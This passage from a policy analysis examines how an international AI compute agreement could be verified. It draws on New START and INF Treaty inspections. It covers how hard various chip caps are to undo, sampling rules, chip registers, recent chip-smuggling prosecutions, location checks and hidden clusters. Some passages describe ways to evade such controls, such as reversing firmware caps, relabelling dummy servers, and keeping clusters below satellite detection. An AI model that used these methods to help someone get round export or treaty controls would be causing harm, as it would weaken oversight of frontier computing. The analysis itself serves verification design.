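In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. It stopped sending all the data and notifications the treaty required, including those on its own conversions, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits anyway. The disagreement over the American conversions was unresolved when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the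 Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry blames US missile defences and unspecified "illegitimate steps" for the suspension, but does not mention the launch tubes or bombers.

By then the US Air Force had shown that Russia was right about the bombers. It estimated in 2024 that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) quotes an official in the bomber programme who called the work "relatively easy". The Air Force expected to finish by 2029 and could do much of the work during scheduled maintenance.

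After New START expired, the command in charge of the converted bombers said it was ready to make them nuclear-capable again. Congress had permitted this but not required it, and in February there was no official decision to expand the arsenal, according to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*.

### How reversible is a capped chip?

Treaty negotiators should ask how long it would take to undo a conversion or buy a replacement, how much that would cost, and whether an inspector would notice. Whether the conversion is "irreversible" is the wrong test, because a government with enough money can undo or replace almost anything. An AI agreement could set minimums for time, cost, and likelihood of detection before exempting any capped hardware from workload inspection.

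The table applies these measures to a pool of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figures are rough guesses. They assume a technician needs five minutes per cable and a laboratory workstation could repair one fused chip a day without destroying it, which may be impossible.

| Cap | Time to undo | Cost | What an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed cable | About a week for 20 technicians | Cables and switches | New cables and switches in the hall |
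| Firmware limit | Perhaps a night, once someone has found a method | Developing the method, then almost nothing per chip | Nothing from outside the chip |
| Blown fuse | Nearly three years with ten workstations | A specialised laboratory and many ruined chips | Chips missing from racks, or physical changes in a sample |
| Missing circuit | As long as it takes to obtain other chips | About $310 million for new H100s at 2025 prices | Deliveries of new hardware |

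A firmware limit does worst on all three. Reversing a B-52's conversion takes time in a workshop, but once NiceHash had defeated Nvidia's mining limiter, owners could restore their cards' mining speed with software, without opening them.

Removing a cable is like cutting a bomber at an assembly joint, because the operator can easily undo either one. It is still a better limit than firmware, since inspectors can see whether the cable is there. A blown fuse is much harder to undo, provided the chip's circuits read it directly.

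Leaving a circuit out of a chip is the closest equivalent to cutting the wing off a bomber, because the owner can restore the missing capability only by replacing the whole chip. The treaty would then depend on keeping uncapped chips away from the ministry.

How long the cap should take to undo depends on the training run that the agreement prohibits. The time to undo the cap plus the time to train the model should be longer than the interval between inspections plus the time the other parties need to respond. With 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, a week of cabling followed by a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 299 days. With unannounced visits every three months, the other parties would have about seven months to respond after the first visit that could reveal the cables.

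Under the MIRI draft's threshold, the total is only about ten days, so without constant monitoring, the cap would have to take much longer to undo.

A government might not need to undo every cap. Ten workstations could repair 1,000 fused chips in 100 days. Those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in another 29 days if nothing else limited their links, so the effort would take a little over four months instead of three years. The standard should therefore specify the time to restore enough chips for a prohibited run rather than the whole pool.

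Temporary reversal is also more useful with chips than with bombers. A country that restored a bomber's nuclear capability and converted it again before the next inspection would have gained little, whereas an operator who removed the cap from a cluster and later put it back could keep the model trained in between. Evidence of past tampering therefore matters more for chips, so an inspector who finds the cap in place still has to establish that it was there all along.

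Negotiators should also consider what would happen if inspections stopped, as New START inspections did in 2020. A limit on link speed that depends on leaving out cables would lose most of its value within weeks, whereas chips built without fast ports would give the other parties more time to decide how to respond.

### Settling a disagreement about a cap

An agreement should define the capability that a chip must lose, not just the part its maker must remove. A commenter on Podvig's post pointed out that one type of Russian launch tube has no gas generator, so a rule about removing gas generators would make no sense for it. Different companies' accelerators likewise use different ports and circuits to do the same job. A limit on the data that can leave a fixed set of accelerators would apply to all of them.

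Even with such a definition, two governments may disagree about how easily someone could remove a particular cap. They could ask a joint team of engineers to try, giving them a sample of chips and a fixed period, perhaps six months. The team would report how long removal took and what it cost, which would be better evidence than an exhibition arranged by the owner. But if both countries used the same chip, a team member who found a flaw might report it only to their own government, which could then exploit it. Each government could reduce that risk by also running its own tests, though it could keep those findings secret too.

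The treaty would also have to say how to count chips while their caps are in dispute. New START in effect let the owner decide, so the United States could leave the 56 tubes and 41 bombers out of its total while Russia objected. The opposite rule would count a chip as uncapped until the other side accepted the cap. That would give the owner a reason to choose a design that would convince the other side, but the other side could keep objecting to stop the owner from using the exemption. It might help to set a deadline after which the joint team's result would settle any remaining disagreement.

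New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead even though it could carry many, partly because both sides considered slow aircraft less threatening than missiles. An AI agreement could similarly count a capped chip as a fraction of an uncapped one, with a larger fraction for caps that are easier to undo. If an H100 with removable cables counted as half, a ministry allowed 2,000 uncapped H100s could instead have 4,000 of the capped ones. Choosing the fractions would be contentious, but a disagreement over one cap would affect how many chips with that cap the ministry could have, rather than whether it could have any.

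## Factory gates and chip registers: keeping uncapped chips out

A cap that both governments accept does little if the ministry can bring uncapped accelerators into the same building or run them elsewhere. American inspectors faced a similar problem in 1988 at a Soviet missile factory that could have shipped banned missiles among permitted ones, so they lived at the factory gate to check what left.

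### The gate at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Votkinsk factory in the Urals had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and continued to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. Lifflander (2015) writes that the missiles received their warheads after leaving the factory, so inspectors could not use the neutron test mentioned earlier.

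The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket motor plant in Utah. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, set out what happened at the Votkinsk gate:

1. The factory declared any shipment large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, and stated whether it contained a missile or stage of at least that size.
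2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle on its way out. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but supposedly carried no such missile, the factory had to show that nothing inside was an SS-20.
4. If the factory had declared a missile, inspectors could measure its canister from outside and X-ray it. Eight times a year they could also look inside a canister.

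The Americans checked the length of each missile's second stage to tell the SS-20 (2.87 metres) from the SS-25 (3.07 metres). They learned how many large missiles left the factory each month, but little about how the missiles worked.

The equipment arrived late. According to The American Conservative, the first inspectors had little more than clipboards and soon gave up on the rail scales, which were too complex and hard to maintain. The X-ray system, CargoScan, was not ready until February 1990, about 20 months after the treaty took effect. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that a year in, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. In March 1990 a missile left the site while the two sides were arguing over whether the machine was ready. Lifflander calls the episode a rare low point.

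A delay like that would be more serious at a computing site. In 20 months, 10,000 uncapped H100s at 40% of peak speed could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An AI agreement should therefore require both sides to approve the inspection equipment before the first chips arrive.

### A gate for accelerators

At a defence computing site, inspectors could work in a handover building outside the secure area, where the supplier would deliver the chips. The inspectors would check each chip against a register, test its cap, take a random sample for imaging, and seal the rest into cabinets. The host's staff would then move the cabinets inside, and after that the inspectors would watch only the perimeter.

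Inspectors at Votkinsk checked what left, while inspectors here would mainly check what entered. They would also need to watch the exits, since someone could take a chip to a workshop, remove its cap and bring it back.

Checking chips only at the gate works better for some caps than for others. A chip built without a fast port stays capped wherever the host installs it, but inspectors at the gate wouldn't notice if the host broke a wiring limit by rewiring the hall. Seals also need periodic checks. The host could bring randomly chosen cabinets back to the handover building for these, but it would first have to interrupt their work and erase their data. A ministry that wants to keep inspectors out would therefore do better to accept chips with missing circuits than a limit on wiring.

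The gate is harder to run because chips are so small. At the Utah plant, Soviet inspectors could examine cargo declared to be more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. An accelerator module fits in a rucksack and costs about $31,000. To bring in 2,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two years, the host would have to smuggle 40 a week for a year. Inspectors could stop this only by searching nearly every bag and delivery, and the host would not want foreigners to X-ray many of the items entering a secret site.

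Loose modules are useless without servers, power and cooling, and an eight-chip H100 server weighs around 130 kilograms, so inspectors could concentrate on server-sized equipment. But the site would have legitimate reasons to bring in ordinary servers, and its engineers could later add smuggled modules to any that had suitable sockets and power supplies. Inspectors would have to check servers for these sockets and power supplies at the gate.

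### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot image every chip, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose a pool has N chips, r of them uncapped, and inspectors examine n. Each uncapped chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so they all escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. If the inspectors accept a probability β of missing them all, they need

n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

The table applies this to a pool of 50,000 chips, with β = 0.05. The middle column uses the MIRI draft's speed assumptions and supposes that slow links don't hold back the uncapped chips.

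| Uncapped chips in the pool | FLOP they could perform in two years | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 75 |
| 500 | 3 × 10^25 | 299 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^24 | 1,476 |
| 16 | 10^24 | About 8,540 |

A treaty that bans only the largest runs therefore needs very few checks. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine 17% of the pool. If each check destroyed the chip, 299 checks would cost about $9 million in H100s and 8,540 would cost about $265 million.

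Repeated visits are cheaper if the check leaves the chip intact. If there are 16 uncapped chips, a sample of 299 has only a 9% chance of including any of them. If inspectors drew a new sample of that size every three months, the chance that at least one sample included an uncapped chip would rise to 54% after two years, about as long as 16 chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose which chips to test, that the host cannot swap a chip after it is chosen and before it is tested, and that the test never misses an uncapped chip. If the test detected only half of the uncapped chips, inspectors would need twice as many checks. Inspectors also cannot find a chip by sampling if it is missing from the list they choose from.

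Inspectors would have to sample replacement chips at the gate as carefully as the first delivery. If 5% of the pool failed each year, the ministry would need 2,500 replacements annually. Inspectors would also want each broken chip returned, so that the ministry could not report false failures to exceed the treaty's limit on the pool. The ministry might insist on shredding broken chips because they could hold secret data. It could do this at the gate after inspectors had checked each chip's fingerprint, which would have to be readable even on a dead chip. Network cards and switches need the same checks if they could defeat the cap.

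### A register from the factory onward

Checks at the factory gate miss chips that never pass through it, so the parties also need to know where all the other accelerators are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They think such a system could work today because production depends on so few companies. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

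The first gap in a register is at the chip factory. Many chips on each silicon wafer don't work, so a factory could hide working chips by reporting them as defective. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If a factory made 10,000 wafers and reported 40 working chips from each instead of the actual 42, it would have 20,000 unregistered chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months. Inspectors would need to see the test results and watch the factory destroy its rejects.

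Memory shipments provide a second count. Each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so those 20,000 chips would need 100,000 stacks. If memory companies had shipped 100,000 more stacks than the registered chips required, someone would have to explain the difference. Packaging plants could provide a third count. To hide the chips, a government would then have to falsify the records of several companies at once, some of them probably in other countries.

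After packaging, the register has to track each chip through assembly, shipping, resale and repair. The serial number should be stored in the chip itself, not just printed on a label, along with a secret key. An inspector can then send the chip a random message and check that it returns a valid signature, which a dummy chip could not produce.

Domestic fabrication would weaken these checks, because one government could control the chip factory, the memory plant and the packaging line. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. They propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. But they don't explain how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement at home, which may be the hardest part. The operators of a known factory could under-report its output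 and would need to hide only a few boxes of chips.

Inspectors would probably do better to count finished units at the packaging plant, where each processor is joined to its memory, than to put a Votkinsk-style gate at each chip factory. Boxes of wafers are much harder to control than railcars. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, or about 1,500 chips the size of an H100, and one person can lift it.

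### What smugglers have managed

Recent American prosecutions show how people evade much looser controls. In November 2025 Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Texas over a scheme to send $160 million of H100s and H200s to China and Hong Kong. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that his company was a shell with almost no assets, financed by more than $50 million in transfers that prosecutors traced to China. Shipping papers described the chips as adapter modules and similar goods.

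A larger case involves servers widely believed to come from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants conspired to divert them to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 16,000 H100s, though some servers may have held more expensive chips.

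A US Commerce Department officer inspected the supposed stock. According to the indictment, the smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers in December 2025 and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker accused of helping to stage the dummies and lying to the officer, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and a third defendant is a fugitive.

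The inspection failed because the officer checked only the labels on boxes. Requiring a few randomly chosen servers to start up and sign a message would have exposed the dummies within minutes. Inspectors at a defence site could require the same in the handover building, before the machines hold any secrets.

Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips these cases represent. The office of US Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The penalties have not always been severe. In June 2026 a court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, as Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

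Unlike these smugglers, a government that broke a treaty could order its own customs officers to let the chips through, and its records would not end up in an American court. However, exporters currently have no duty to account for every chip from the factory onward. A working register might have revealed the missing servers long before the warehouse inspection.

### Asking a chip where it is

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional summary that says the bill requires location verification for some exported chips. But the bill's text, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lets the Commerce Department choose among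 software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger, objects that regular audits give a smuggler time to move the chips, and that the department has a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed approved it in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

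The most demanding form of location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key.

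The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors' location for government audits.

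Militaries would resist all of this at secret sites. The computers there usually have no outside connection, and regular replies would reveal to a rival which sites were in use and perhaps where to aim in a war. The bill covers only exported chips, so it does not settle what the American armed forces would accept at home.

One solution is to require location checks everywhere except in the exempted pool. Inspectors at the gate would record each chip's entry in the register, and the chip would then stop responding to the checks. Any chip that stopped responding without passing through a gate would prompt an inspection. The timing check is much too coarse to show that a chip is inside a particular hall, so within the pool the parties would have to rely on seals, sampling and the perimeter anyway.

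### Clusters too small to find

A register that starts when the agreement does misses every chip made earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months if they were as fast as H100s.

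An inspector also can't work out where the chips are just from knowing who owns them. Epoch had traced only 15% of the total to specific facilities, though it was looking only for large ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous clusters became smaller, this search would fail before the other parts of verification. Inspectors in a monitored facility can check every chip, even if a violation takes only a few, and a production register also records each chip. But finding a hidden cluster depends on its power use, its cooling equipment and the people who know about it. A smaller cluster uses less power, needs less cooling and involves fewer people, and it could fit in more buildings.

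The table gives their estimates of what an observer might notice, with training times at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A 10-megawatt load and a large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
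| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looked for data centres in satellite images found all of those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar limit because smaller data centres are so numerous. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed. The lower figure rests, as they acknowledge, on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

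These numbers are a problem for most of the thresholds that negotiators might choose. About 2,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in two years with 8-bit arithmetic, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small. Reaching 10^27 FLOP, the limit used in two of the proposals compared, would require about 20,000 chips over the same period. Satellites would probably find a site that large unless the owner took trouble to hide it.

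Armed forces are also unusually well placed to hide a cluster because they have bunkers, generators and thousands of buildings that outsiders cannot enter. Inspectors would at least know where the exempted hall was, but an undeclared one could be on an ordinary air base whose power use nobody would question.

The best time to search for undeclared chips is when the agreement begins, because a working register would stop new chips from reaching hidden sites. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) describes how the INF Treaty began with a detailed exchange of data on missiles and their locations, followed by inspections to confirm the data. An AI agreement could do the same with chips, check the declarations against sales records, and give owners a few months to declare forgotten stock without penalty.

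Informants could also help. A bill that the Senate has passed would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. But revealing a secret military cluster would probably be a crime, so the treaty would have to oblige each government to protect people who did so. It is hard to imagine an intelligence agency supporting that.

Hidden chips wear out. If 5% failed each year, a stock of 10,000 would fall to about 8,600 after three years. But if better algorithms cut the computation a model needs by two-thirds each year, the remaining chips could do work that would have taken about 230,000 chips at the start.

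### Borrowing civilian computers

A ministry may not need to own uncapped chips. It could rent a civilian cluster over a network, and only the finished model would pass through its gate, on a disk. The training data would not reveal the project either, because a trillion or more tokens of text take up only a few terabytes. Much of that text is public, so the ministry would not have to show the cloud company any secrets.

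The November 2026 export rule on remote access addresses the same loophole for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence bill, also covers remote access, according to Eastland. Investigators have an example in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. It faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

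An agreement would normally subject the civilian cluster to workload inspection, so inspectors should notice a prohibited run there whoever ordered it. The danger is greater in countries that have not joined. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft restricts cloud access for states outside the agreement, and only two others require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

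A ministry could also split reinforcement learning between the two kinds of hardware, generating the answers on its capped chips and doing the training on a civilian cluster. Inspectors at the civilian cluster would see the training but not where the answers had come from. They should therefore apply the treaty's limit to the whole job, including the computation that produced its training data. If the operator could not account for that computation, the inspectors would have grounds to stop the run.
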